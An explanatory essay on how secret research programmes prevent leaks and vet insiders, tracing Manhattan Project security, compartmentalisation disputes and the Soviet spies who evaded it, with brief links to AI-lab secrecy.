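# Preventing leaks and screening for disloyalty in secret research programmes

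## What leak prevention and loyalty screening each try to do

A secret research programme is an effort to discover or build something whose details its sponsors want to keep from rivals. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Its security system became a model for secret government work during the Cold War, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now face a similar problem keeping their work secret.

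Security officers in a secret research programme try to keep information from getting out and to find insiders who mean the programme harm. These goals overlap, because a spy threatens both, but they require different measures. A locked document room protects papers from a visitor or a gossiping engineer, but not from a spy who has the key. Nor does a careful inquiry into applicants' foreign ties prevent an honest physicist from discussing his work on a train.

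### Terms

A leak is any disclosure of protected information, careless or deliberate, to someone not cleared to have it. Espionage is secretly gathering such information for a foreign state or rival, or passing it to one. Every protected document a spy hands over is therefore also a leak, but many leaks don't involve spies. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, most of the leaks that investigators uncovered in the project came from carelessness or ignorance.

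A hostile insider is someone who uses authorised access to harm the programme by spying, theft or sabotage. Disloyalty is a settled intention to serve another cause or power against the programme. Investigators can only infer that intention from conduct and associations, so they can make mistakes. They may suspect someone with radical friends who never betrays anything, and overlook someone who sells documents to pay off a debt but has never voiced a worrying opinion.

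Official usage blurs these distinctions. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, counts anyone who has or had authorised access as an insider, and any harm that such a person does, "wittingly or unwittingly", as an insider threat. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve "insider" for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They note that the British government's authority on personnel security used a similarly narrow definition until 2023, when it adopted one that makes everyone in an organisation an insider. *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 2012 White House policy that put leakers, spies and terrorists into one category, which meant that agencies could use their spy-hunters against people they suspected of leaking.

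A programme relies mainly on information control to prevent leaks. This means limiting where information can go, through measures such as classification, censorship, access limits and leak investigations. To guard against hostile insiders, it relies on screening, or vetting, which means investigating a person's background, ties and conduct to decide whether to trust them with access. It also relies on counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating other people's spying, including by watching their agents and reading their messages. A clearance is an official decision that a person may have access to secret information. Need-to-know is the rule that even a cleared person sees only what the job requires. Compartmentalisation applies that rule to the whole organisation by dividing a programme so that each group knows only its own part.

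American rules combine these measures. Barack Obama's December 2009 order on classified information, available on govinfo, lets a person see a classified item only if they have a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that item. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), Bill Clinton's order on clearances, bases eligibility on a personal history that indicates loyalty to the United States, as well as on discretion, sound judgment and willingness to follow the handling rules. These qualities are distinct, since a loyal person may gossip and a spy who wants to avoid detection has every reason to be discreet and follow the rules.

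Loyalty has also been a condition of employment in its own right. According to ODNI's *Executive Orders*, a list kept by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, a 1953 order required "complete and unswerving loyalty" of everyone in government departments, whether or not they handled secrets.

### Five types of insider

It helps to ask which kind of person each security measure could catch. Five types cover most cases, though a person can move from one type to another.

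| Type | What screening may find before access | What may expose the person later |
|---|---|---|
| Careless talker | Perhaps a record of mishandled papers | Censorship, document checks, leak inquiries |
| Person who discloses on principle | Usually nothing, if the decision follows sight of the secret | Copying records; the publication itself |
| Recruited agent | Foreign contacts, travel or debts, if recruitment came first | Counterintelligence against the foreign service; reports of an approach |
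| Volunteer spy | Little, if the offer to spy came after hiring | Unexplained money, colleagues' reports, intercepted messages |
| Saboteur | Grievances or hostile ties | Equipment inspections; a two-person rule |

Investigating the politics of people who leak secrets through carelessness is wasted effort, because they have no hostile intention to find. CISA gives the examples of someone who mistypes an email address and sends a document to a competitor, and someone who loses a storage device. Training, handling rules and censorship work reasonably well against such leaks.

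People who disclose on principle fit badly into CISA's account of insider threats. It attributes intentional threats to personal gain or a wish to harm the organisation, including to "get even" after a missed promotion. Someone who gives a newspaper evidence of what they believe is wrongdoing may have neither motive, may sincerely pass every loyalty test, and may see the disclosure as an act of loyalty. This is the one kind of leak that less secrecy might remedy. FAS quotes the late Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan: "If you want a secret respected, see that it's respectable in the first place." Investigators at least learn of this kind of leak when the material is published, whereas a spy tries to keep a leak hidden.

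With spies, the question is who made the first move. Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those whom a capable outside organisation, such as a foreign intelligence service, recruits and directs. Recruitment leaves something to find, since a recruiter has to approach people and some of them may report it. They often don't. When researchers sent employees simulated recruitment messages modelled on real ones, in the experiment behind MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, no more than 39% reported them. (MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the US government.)

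When someone volunteers, colleagues have no such approach to report, and volunteers may be the larger group. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat* (2024), a training sheet from the US defence department's information systems agency, cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced 14.0% of the insiders it covers, or 157 people. That figure is for malicious insiders in general, so it is weak evidence about spies in particular.

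The DISA sheet also reports that 80% of the known spies showed behaviour of security concern. This figure covers only spies who were caught, so it is not a detection rate, and it means little without knowing how many loyal employees behave the same way.

A programme can seal every channel through which information might escape and still lose a machine to a saboteur who knows how to damage it. Inspections help guard against sabotage, as does a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive act together.

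### The spy who breaks no access rule

A spy who has a clearance, has signed the agreement and reads only what the job requires meets all three conditions of the 2009 order. The crime is what the spy does with the information afterwards, and until then the access records look like those of any diligent employee. DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders* states that traditional access controls won't stop insiders because they already have access.

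The standard example is Ana Montes, who was the top political and military analyst on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that she spied for Cuba for nearly 17 years before her arrest in September 2001. WTOP's *City of Secrets*, which draws on court documents, says she was already "a fully recruited spy" when she started at the agency in 1985, so entry screening failed to catch her. Controls on documents did not catch her either, because she took none. CNN (2016), citing the FBI, reports that she memorised the details at work and typed them up at home. She then copied them onto encrypted discs for her handlers.

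Her case also shows a limit of computer monitoring. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from the NITTF, the task force that sets standards for US agencies, sensibly requires detection programmes to cover classified information outside the network as well as on it. But software that looks for unusual behaviour depends on spying to make someone's work look unusual, and reading about Cuba was Montes's job. After the FBI began to close in on her, its operatives filmed her conduct away from the office, such as calls from pay phones while she carried a mobile phone in her purse.

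According to WTOP, Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, had spoken openly against American policy in Central America in an earlier government job, and those opinions drew Cuban officials to her. Rejecting every applicant with such opinions would have kept her out, along with a great many people who were no danger to anyone. When hostile insiders are rare, even a fairly accurate loyalty test flags mostly innocent people.

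### A simple model of the loss

The harm that spies do depends on how many get in, how much each can reach and how long they last. As a rough formula:

*Expected loss = hostile insiders who pass screening × reports each can reach in a year × years before detection*

In an invented example, four hostile people apply to a programme and screening stops half of them, so two get in. Each can access 100 reports a year and works there for three years before being detected. The expected loss is 2 × 100 × 3 = 600 reports.

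If the managers compartmentalise, each spy might reach only 50 reports a year, but spies might also become harder to notice, so that detection takes six years. The expected loss would then be 2 × 50 × 6, which is still 600 reports, and research groups could no longer talk to each other. If detection took four years instead, the loss would fall to 400. More generally, if compartments multiply access by *a* and time to detection by *b*, they reduce the loss only when *a* × *b* is less than 1.

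Other changes to the original programme would reduce the calculated loss more. Screening that stopped three of the four applicants would cut it to 300, as would catching each spy in half the time. Stopping every careless leak would leave it at 600, because the formula does not include careless leaks. A spy who lasted as long as Montes would have a far larger effect than any of these changes, because 16 years of undetected work at 100 reports a year comes to 1,600 reports from one person.

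The model counts every report as equal, though one drawing of a working device may matter more than the other 599. It omits sabotage and the innocent applicants whom screening turns away. It also assumes that anyone hostile was already hostile on their first day, whereas the 1995 order requires repeat investigations because people's circumstances may change. Managers also cannot observe two of the three factors at the time. Officials who wrote the Manhattan Project's internal history in 1944 believed that they had kept spies from passing on any substantial information, but Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that they were mistaken.

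### Where the goals may conflict, and where they may help each other

We have to rely on experience for what we can't learn from the model, and there is little formal evidence. Martin and Mercer, who come from the field, say that personnel security relies heavily on established practices, many of which have limited empirical support. We can at least test some claims against the historical record. Here are six ways in which protecting information might make it harder to find hostile insiders, or finding them might make it harder to protect information.

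- Leak cases and spy cases compete for the same investigators. In the Manhattan Project one counterintelligence detachment handled both, and FAS counts more than 1,500 leak investigations there beside more than 1,000 into suspected subversion.
- Compartments hide a colleague's conduct. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes how need-to-know can keep a scientist from fully discussing results with an equally cleared colleague in another group. People who may not ask about each other's work are badly placed to notice when something about it is odd.
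- Secret evidence may be useless in court. Quist's example is the Iran-Contra affair, in which prosecutors dropped some charges against the White House aide Oliver North because the documents they needed were classified. The problem reaches clearance hearings too, since the 1995 order lets an agency head withhold any step of an appeal that would reveal classified information.
- Leak hunts discourage reporting. The 2009 order provides for sanctions against negligent disclosure as well as deliberate disclosure, so an employee who talked too freely to a friendly stranger, and later suspects that the stranger was a recruiter, has a reason to keep quiet. DISA lists reluctance to turn in a co-worker among the reasons why insiders escape notice. Neither that nor the MITRE experiment establishes that leak hunts are to blame, so this claim starts out weaker than the others.
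- Screening drives away or shuts out talent. Quist quotes official complaints from 1949 and 1970 that classified laboratories struggled to recruit good scientists, though these concerned secrecy more than vetting. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* raises the vetting problem directly: a government AI project might find background checks impossible to complete for a large fraction of the researchers it wanted, given how many come from China. Suspicion can cost a programme people it already has, as well. The CIA's hunt for a Soviet spy in its own ranks between 1961 and 1974 ruined or damaged the careers of as many as 50 loyal officers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy*.
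- Background files become secrets to protect. For the most sensitive posts the 1995 order calls for financial reports that cover the employee's spouse and dependent children, as well as information on foreign travel. A foreign recruiter would like to read the same file. Situational Awareness, an essay series on AI, includes US clearance files in its list of what intelligence agencies have managed to take.

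The goals can also support each other. An inquiry into a careless remark may uncover a spy, which is why Manhattan Project investigators followed up even trivial cases. Screening, if it works, leaves fewer hostile people for access controls to contain, and access controls limit what a spy who passes screening can take. Need-to-know rules can also help expose a spy who wants more than the job allows. Under the 1995 order, employees should challenge requests for access that do not seem well-founded, so the spy has to ask, and someone may remember the request.

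Compartments may even speed up an investigation. If a compromised report went to twelve people instead of twelve hundred, investigators have fewer people to check, and under the 1995 order they may ask for the financial and travel records of employees who had the opportunity to pass such material to a foreign power. Compartmentalisation would then shorten the time before detection, whereas in the invented example it doubled that time.

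## Security in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The US Army took over the atomic bomb programme from a civilian research office in 1942, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves took command that September. The programme soon expanded beyond a few university laboratories as the Army built production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the bomb. Research continued at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. The project needed tens of thousands of people, and Groves wanted to keep its purpose secret from most of them.

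### From whom Groves kept the secret

Groves's first concern was Germany. The National Counterintelligence Center explains that the project's leaders did not want the Axis powers even to know that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons. If German leaders found out, they might speed up their own programme or send spies and saboteurs to America, and the Allies would lose the advantage of surprise. The Department of Energy, which keeps the project's records, judges that security officials succeeded in keeping the Axis from finding out. But Germany did not test their security hard. Investigators found no Axis espionage against the project during the war. John Lansdale, a Cleveland lawyer who ran security for Groves, recalls in *Military Service* (1987) that when an Allied party reached a German atomic laboratory in April 1945, it found a reactor too small to sustain a chain reaction.

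Officials also wanted to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, although it was an ally, but the Department of Energy considers them less successful at this. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) blames a "huge blind spot", saying American officials did not realise the Soviets were bent on stealing the secret. That can't be the whole explanation, because Army intelligence, according to Lansdale, regarded Russia as an enemy from the beginning, and in early 1943 Army agents were hiding microphones in the homes of Communists in California.

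Groves also kept the project secret from most of the American government. He told the State Department nothing about it, so when he needed to know whether the government could make atomic agreements with other countries without a treaty, Lansdale did the legal research himself. The secrecy caused a problem in 1945, after American diplomats had tentatively agreed to give France an occupation zone that contained the German atomic laboratories. The diplomats refused to reopen the matter without a reason, and Groves would not give one, so the War Department planned a military operation to reach the laboratories before the French did.

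The project was harder to keep secret from Congress, which controlled the money. At first the Army could pay for it from its general engineering budget, but by early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. With President Roosevelt's approval, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed the leaders of both parties in the House in February and in the Senate in June. The congressional leaders then arranged the funding without telling other members what it was for. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, had heard rumours of waste and in February 1945 insisted on seeing the sites. Stimson persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit, and in May Engel and four other committee members toured Oak Ridge.

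### The rules on information

The scientists had begun to limit what they published in 1940, but they were much less careful in conversation. In February 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of the civilian programme, asked Lansdale to find out how well Berkeley was keeping the secret. Lansdale went there in civilian clothes and posed as a lawyer who wanted to do some research before joining up. He walked through two open gates marked "No Visitors" to the site of a new cyclotron, a machine for studying atoms, and concluded that he could easily have stolen the blueprints. The construction superintendent told him that the scientists were seeking a "new explosive". The dean of the law school also knew about it, and two young scientists at the faculty club described their work on separating the isotopes of uranium. Lansdale met only one person who was at all reticent. He later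 returned in uniform and read extracts from his diary to the laboratory's staff.

The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, used need-to-know to decide both who could have classified information and how much they received. Managers also had to divide employees into small teams where possible, and teams could not inspect or discuss each other's work.

The civilian office had mainly compartmentalised research, but the Army extended the practice to factories and suppliers. District staff split up the blueprints for production plants so that nobody could learn much about the whole from one set. Suppliers had to make a piece of equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms to disguise what the materials were for. Most workers did not know what their own plant made. At the electromagnetic plant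 in Oak Ridge, which separated uranium, officials gave some workers a false explanation. Because security officers could tell staff little about the work, they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front when asking them to keep quiet.

Scientists in different laboratories needed to exchange more information than factory workers did. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos. They agreed that the two laboratories should share information only if it would help the work at both. The agreement ruled out exchanges about production reactors, military weapons and the timing of various developments. It named the people who could exchange information and specified that they do so through formal reports, secret letters or visits. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated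 group leader had to travel to Chicago.

The Army did not control the press, so the project relied on voluntary censorship. Groves feared that a request for silence might do more harm than good, but he gave way. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, the military use of radioactive materials, or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. District staff eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. At Oak Ridge and Hanford they allowed some local news, such as reports of land purchases, because complete silence would have attracted more attention.

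Some stories still got past press censorship. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said workers at Oak Ridge were making a secret weapon that might end the war. The Nuclear Museum's *media censorship* page describes another report that correctly gave the name and location of Los Alamos, identified Oppenheimer as its director and alluded to explosives.

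### Investigators and clearances

Under a wartime agreement, the Army handled security among its own people and contractors, and the FBI handled most other civilian security. This made the FBI responsible for the bomb project until September 1942, although Lansdale said nobody had told it that the project existed. The Army then took over, and Lansdale set up a private channel to the FBI. He also built a separate investigative network inside the Army, with one officer in each regional command who reported to him instead of to the commanding general.

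The network soon had several hundred officers and agents. In January 1944 the Army moved most of its counterintelligence agents into a new detachment within the Manhattan District. The detachment grew from 25 officers and 137 enlisted men to 148 officers and 161 enlisted men. They worked at sites including Oak Ridge, Chicago, St. Louis and Los Alamos, as Tagg notes in *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (2016).

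When suspected espionage cases increased in 1943, Groves had some agents take cover jobs in project offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and checked suspects' records. Permanent surveillance squads followed people, using telephoto lenses and hidden recorders. Aftergood quotes an official account of one agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

Sources disagree about who checked new staff. The Nuclear Museum says the FBI investigated every worker, often for several weeks, and sometimes contacted relatives or former employers. Lansdale says his Army network did all the investigative work for access to secret information and consulted the FBI's files. He ran the network, so his account is probably more reliable on how scientists got their clearances. After the routine check, agents made a second, more thorough inquiry into anyone whose record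 was worrying or incomplete. These were typically scientists and technicians recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control.

Lansdale treated Communist Party members and clear sympathisers as security risks. He regarded very liberal opinions, or membership of an organisation the party controlled, only as reasons to look further. He had great difficulty getting other officers to respect this distinction. When he started reviewing the Army's investigation reports in 1941, he found many of the conclusions "appalling", because officers were basing judgements of disloyalty on rumour or their own political leanings.

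In one report, an investigator labelled a major from Cincinnati a Nazi sympathiser on evidence that Lansdale considered inadequate. The major had belonged to a Bund, a German-American organisation. General George Patton, who was about to invade North Africa, ordered a ship's captain to lock the major in the brig for the voyage there and back. Lansdale protested without success. The major had no connection with the bomb, but the project later drew its own agents from the same counterintelligence service.

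The project also had to recruit quickly. According to the Manhattan District's *General Personnel* volume, the project needed great numbers of employees from all over the country at a time of critical labour shortage. Its leaders therefore weighed the risk each person posed against what that person could contribute. Groves later said that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" and that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb.

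### The official counts

Groves commissioned a history of the project in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* page. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* gives these figures from its volume on intelligence and security:

| Type of case | Official count |
|---|---|
| Project information passed to unauthorised people | Over 1,500 |
| Violations of handling procedures that led to corrective action | Over 1,200 |
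| General subversive investigations | Over 1,000 |
| Suspected espionage | About 100 |
| Suspected sabotage | About 200 |

The history does not claim that the 100 suspected espionage cases were real, although the New York Times calls them confirmed and the National Counterintelligence Center also writes as if they were actual spying. The sabotage figure shows how far suspicion can exceed proof, because agents investigated every breakdown, fire or accident without an obvious cause and never definitely traced one to enemy agents. When the first large magnets at the electromagnetic plant failed, engineers found rust and dirt in the cooling system. Someone did drive nails through the main power cables of another Oak Ridge plant, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

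Investigators handled about 15 leak cases for every suspected espionage case, and they followed up even unlikely leaks. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually received a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again.

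These figures can't show how accurate the screening was, because they don't include how many people the officers cleared or refused, or how many of the people investigated in the 1,000 subversion cases were innocent.

The history wrongly states that spies passed on little of substance, and it credits prompt action for this. It is wrong even about the chemist Clarence Hiskey, a spy whom investigators had caught.

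### The spies at Berkeley and Chicago

The earliest espionage inquiry was at Berkeley. Many young scientists in the area belonged to the Communist Party, and the Soviet Union had a large consulate in San Francisco. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who headed Army counterintelligence on the West Coast, had agents follow party members on the project and bug their homes. The agents added a wire to the telephones so that the receiver worked as a microphone even when nobody was making a call. Other agents listened around the clock from a switchboard in the basement of a rented house in Oakland.

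In March 1943 agents recorded Joseph Weinberg, a young physicist on the project, agreeing to give Steve Nelson, a local Communist Party leader, information for the Soviet Union. Weinberg explained that he believed in the cause. On another occasion, agents followed two men from Nelson's house and saw them join two others. A street photographer took the group's picture. When the men refused to buy it, the agents did, and used it to identify them. All four were Communists who worked on the project.

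The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them and sent them to posts where they could do little harm. Lansdale thought the guilty should have gone to jail, but he saw no way to try them without revealing secrets. It is unclear how much the Soviets learned from Weinberg. Lansdale says Weinberg described the project to Nelson, but Klehr and Haynes (2023), in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, say the project excluded him before he had access to any secrets.

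Two other Berkeley cases followed. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had been acting as a go-between for people at the laboratory and the Soviets. He refused to identify the friend until Groves ordered him to, and then named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of Romance languages. The university dismissed Chevalier, although the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that he passed on classified information. Less than a year later, a scientist at the laboratory met Soviet consular officials and told them about reactors, some chemical data and the arrival of British scientists. The laboratory dismissed the scientist. The Center does not explain how agents found out about the meeting.

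Hiskey's politics were fairly well known. In 1941 a former teacher told the FBI that he was a Communist, and professors described him to Army investigators as "an out-and-out Red". He nevertheless got a job on the project at Columbia University in New York. His superior there, the Nobel prizewinner Harold Urey, warned him at least once to stop discussing his work with unauthorised employees, but this did not lead anyone to discover his espionage. By March 1942 Hiskey was working with Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer living in the United States illegally.

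Hiskey moved to the Chicago laboratory in October 1943. In 1944 the Army received another tip that he was a Communist, and this time agents followed him and saw him meet a man they later identified as Adams. They illegally entered Adams's New York hotel room and found books on atomic theory and notes suggesting he knew about the project. This account comes from Klehr and Haynes; the National Counterintelligence Center says the FBI learned of the Soviet agent's activities in April 1944.

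Since Hiskey was a reserve officer, the Army could remove him by calling him to active duty and posting him to northern Canada. The day after he received the notice, he met Adams and then flew to Cleveland, where he arranged for another project chemist to meet Adams. An undercover Army investigator sat beside him on the plane. Another investigator searched Hiskey's luggage on the way to Canada and found seven pages of secret notes that outlined the whole project.

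By then a great deal had reached Moscow. Adams had sent about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium with a letter that arrived there in June 1944. In August the head of Soviet military intelligence forwarded another 3,869 pages from Adams to an official overseeing the Soviet bomb programme. Klehr and Haynes think that some of this may have come from someone other than Hiskey, because Adams had been staying in Chicago since December 1942, ten months before Hiskey worked there.

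The FBI started watching Adams in August 1944, but he disappeared in January 1946 and returned to the Soviet Union. Neither he nor Hiskey stood trial for espionage. During the war the Army feared that a trial would reveal the project, and afterwards prosecutors could not use much of the evidence because agents had obtained it through illegal searches.

As far as these accounts show, none of the cases began with a leak inquiry. Surveillance of Communist Party contacts exposed the first group at Berkeley. Oppenheimer's report led investigators to Chevalier, and a tip about Hiskey's politics led agents to follow him and find Adams. Investigations of careless talk were far more numerous but contributed little or nothing to these discoveries.

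Hiskey's politics were therefore a useful clue, and officers had missed or tolerated them three years earlier. But political views were a poor test of who was a spy. Klehr and Haynes list several people who lost their project jobs because of Communist connections, including Martin Kamen of the Radiation Laboratory. They find no evidence that Kamen took large amounts of information. Oppenheimer's political record also looked bad.

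### Oppenheimer's clearance

When Groves chose Oppenheimer to lead Los Alamos in February 1943, Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. Groves knew about his past links to Communism. Oppenheimer had contributed fairly regularly to Communist-supported causes in the 1930s and continued to give money for Spanish war relief through the party until the spring of 1942. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were all former Communists.

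On 29 June Pash, who was still investigating Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". He suggested that Groves could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible, train a deputy who might take over, or summon Oppenheimer to Washington and warn him that the government knew about his affiliations and would tolerate no leaks. Pash recommended the warning because he thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation and the honour that success would bring. He also proposed giving Oppenheimer two bodyguards, who would supposedly protect him from Axis agents but would also watch him.

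Lansdale, however, remembers that Pash strongly recommended against clearance. He also says that the FBI bombarded his office with reports suggesting subversive activity, and that he would ordinarily have refused clearance to anyone with Oppenheimer's record. But after a long interview with Oppenheimer and several conversations with his wife, Kitty, Lansdale concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and would let nothing interfere with the greatest opportunity of his career.

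The microphones at Berkeley had helped to clear Oppenheimer, which an inquiry confined to his past associations could not have done. In the March recording, Nelson and Weinberg complained that he had changed and drifted away from his Communist friends, which Nelson blamed on Kitty's influence. Neither man knew the Army was listening, so their complaints were better evidence than any assurance from Oppenheimer.

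Lansdale recalls that Groves looked hard for someone else who could do Oppenheimer's job. In mid-July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have", because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves thought Oppenheimer was loyal, but told the Secretary of War four years later that an agency responsible only for military security would not have cleared him. Agents continued to watch Oppenheimer, and Lansdale writes that there was never any reason to regret the decision. The government reopened the question of his clearance at a hearing in 1954.

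### The dispute over compartments

Groves was willing to take a risk on one man to save time, but many scientists thought that his rules on information slowed the project far more than any delay over a clearance. Leo Szilard, a project physicist, told a congressional committee after the war that compartments had stopped scientists from realising that they might produce enough uranium-235 for atomic bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. He also argued that compartments did not work very well, since important matters gradually leaked through them.

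Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month. He found the security policy depressing and compared working under it to attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Other critics were milder. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more people from the restrictions, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the Chicago–Los Alamos agreement might prove too strict. British visitors thought the Americans had already taken compartmentalisation too far for efficient work, and found that it also gave the Americans an excuse to withhold information from them.

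Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He believed it also improved efficiency by keeping people to their own jobs instead of letting them satisfy their curiosity. By early 1944 most of the staff had accepted it. James Franck, a project physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but said the policy had wasted talent and precious time.

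It is hard to know whether compartmentalization slowed the project, since nobody could run the project again without it. Szilard's eighteen months is one critic's estimate, and no figures support Groves's claim about efficiency. Some of the smaller harms are clearer. At Los Alamos, for example, Groves forbade discussion of production schedules, although the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* calls this information vital to the laboratory.

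The Hiskey case supports Szilard on leakage. Hiskey, a chemist, worked in one compartment of the project but had an outline of the whole project. Adams's letter to Moscow named Oppenheimer and the physicist Enrico Fermi among the project's leaders and described three methods of producing plutonium, although it wrongly placed a plant in Mississippi.

Groves had planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform and run it as a military laboratory, but many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected strongly. Oppenheimer insisted on free communication within the laboratory, and Groves accepted this in exchange for tight controls around it.

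By June 1943 scientists could see written material if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. No rules governed conversation, but Oppenheimer's staff urged everyone to think before speaking. People from different groups met at a weekly colloquium to discuss technical problems. Groves complained that participants were talking too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer answered that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians.

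Los Alamos strictly controlled residents' contact with the outside. A fence nine and a half feet high, with barbed wire and an alarm, surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. From December 1943, censors read private mail. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency, and Army security men kept watch in nearby towns. Scientists often forgot to secure their documents. Night patrols picked up an average of about thirty a week, and Oppenheimer worried that such lapses would give the military a reason to take over security inside the laboratory.

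This arrangement let scientists solve problems together, but it depended on the loyalty of everyone the guards let in. Two scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and project investigators discovered neither man during the war.

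## Soviet spies in the bomb programme and how they were found

At least six people gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Allied bomb programme and escaped the project's own investigators during the war. Fuchs, Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer worked at Los Alamos, George Koval at Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos. The true number of spies may be higher, because Soviet messages from the period contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person.

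### Fuchs and the British assurance

Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist, joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. Soon afterwards the British received a report from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, that he was a Communist. The chief constable of Birmingham wrote that the report might be biased. In 1940, after Germany invaded France, the British interned Fuchs along with hundreds of other Germans and sent him to a camp in Canada. A tribunal later released him.

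In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist, wanted Fuchs for his bomb research at Birmingham University. Officials told Peierls that he could not tell Fuchs what the work was about. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls's reply that Fuchs would be no use "unless he knew exactly what one was trying to do". The officials gave way. According to *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, on the researcher's blog Coldspur, Fuchs started in May 1941 without full clearance. The formal checks took several months, and some people in MI5, the British security service, were later horrified that ministries had not waited for the results.

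Fuchs offered to spy soon after he learned the purpose of the work. A Soviet document quoted by Spartacus Educational dates his recruitment to August 1941, while The National Archives' catalogue entry for MI5's file on him, *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, gives 1942. If the earlier date is right, he may have become a spy while officials were still deciding whether to trust him.

British investigators seem to have asked mainly whether Fuchs mixed with British Communists. Sir Hartley Shawcross, who prosecuted him in 1950, said they had found no such association and had thought Fuchs was immersed in his research. But the man who put Fuchs in touch with Soviet intelligence was a foreigner whom the authorities did not know to be a Communist. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, told Parliament after the trial that officials had looked into the Gestapo's allegation that Fuchs was a Communist and found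 no support for it. However, MI5's files contain no evidence that anyone examined the allegation.

Fuchs went to New York in December 1943 with a British scientific mission. The 1943 Quebec Agreement, under which Britain, Canada and the United States pooled their atomic work, did not specify how each country should clear its scientists. Britain gave the Manhattan District a written assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy, and the District accepted it "without further inquiry", according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. American officers did not ask what evidence the British had, because Britain was a sovereign ally.

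The committee's staff also argued that nobody could have investigated Fuchs thoroughly, since he had spent most of his life in Germany. But the most important item, the Gestapo report, was in Britain. If the Americans had asked to see the evidence behind the assurance, they might have learned about the report and made their own judgement.

In New York, Fuchs was one of three British scientists with complete access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through fine barriers. His pass for each visit listed the people he could meet, the topics they could discuss and the dates. These limits achieved little. Karl Cohen, who had run Columbia's theoretical group, told the committee that British theorists worked on every part of the bomb problem, so Fuchs probably understood the whole project by the end of 1943 as well as its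 most senior American members did. Cohen thought Fuchs could have reconstructed the plans for the diffusion plant from scattered information.

Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in 1944 and joined the Theoretical Division, led by the physicist Hans Bethe. Bethe said that Fuchs "knew everything we did". Fuchs gave the Soviets extensive data on gaseous diffusion and the design of the plutonium bomb, and later data on British work at Harwell, the atomic laboratory where he became head of theoretical physics in 1946.

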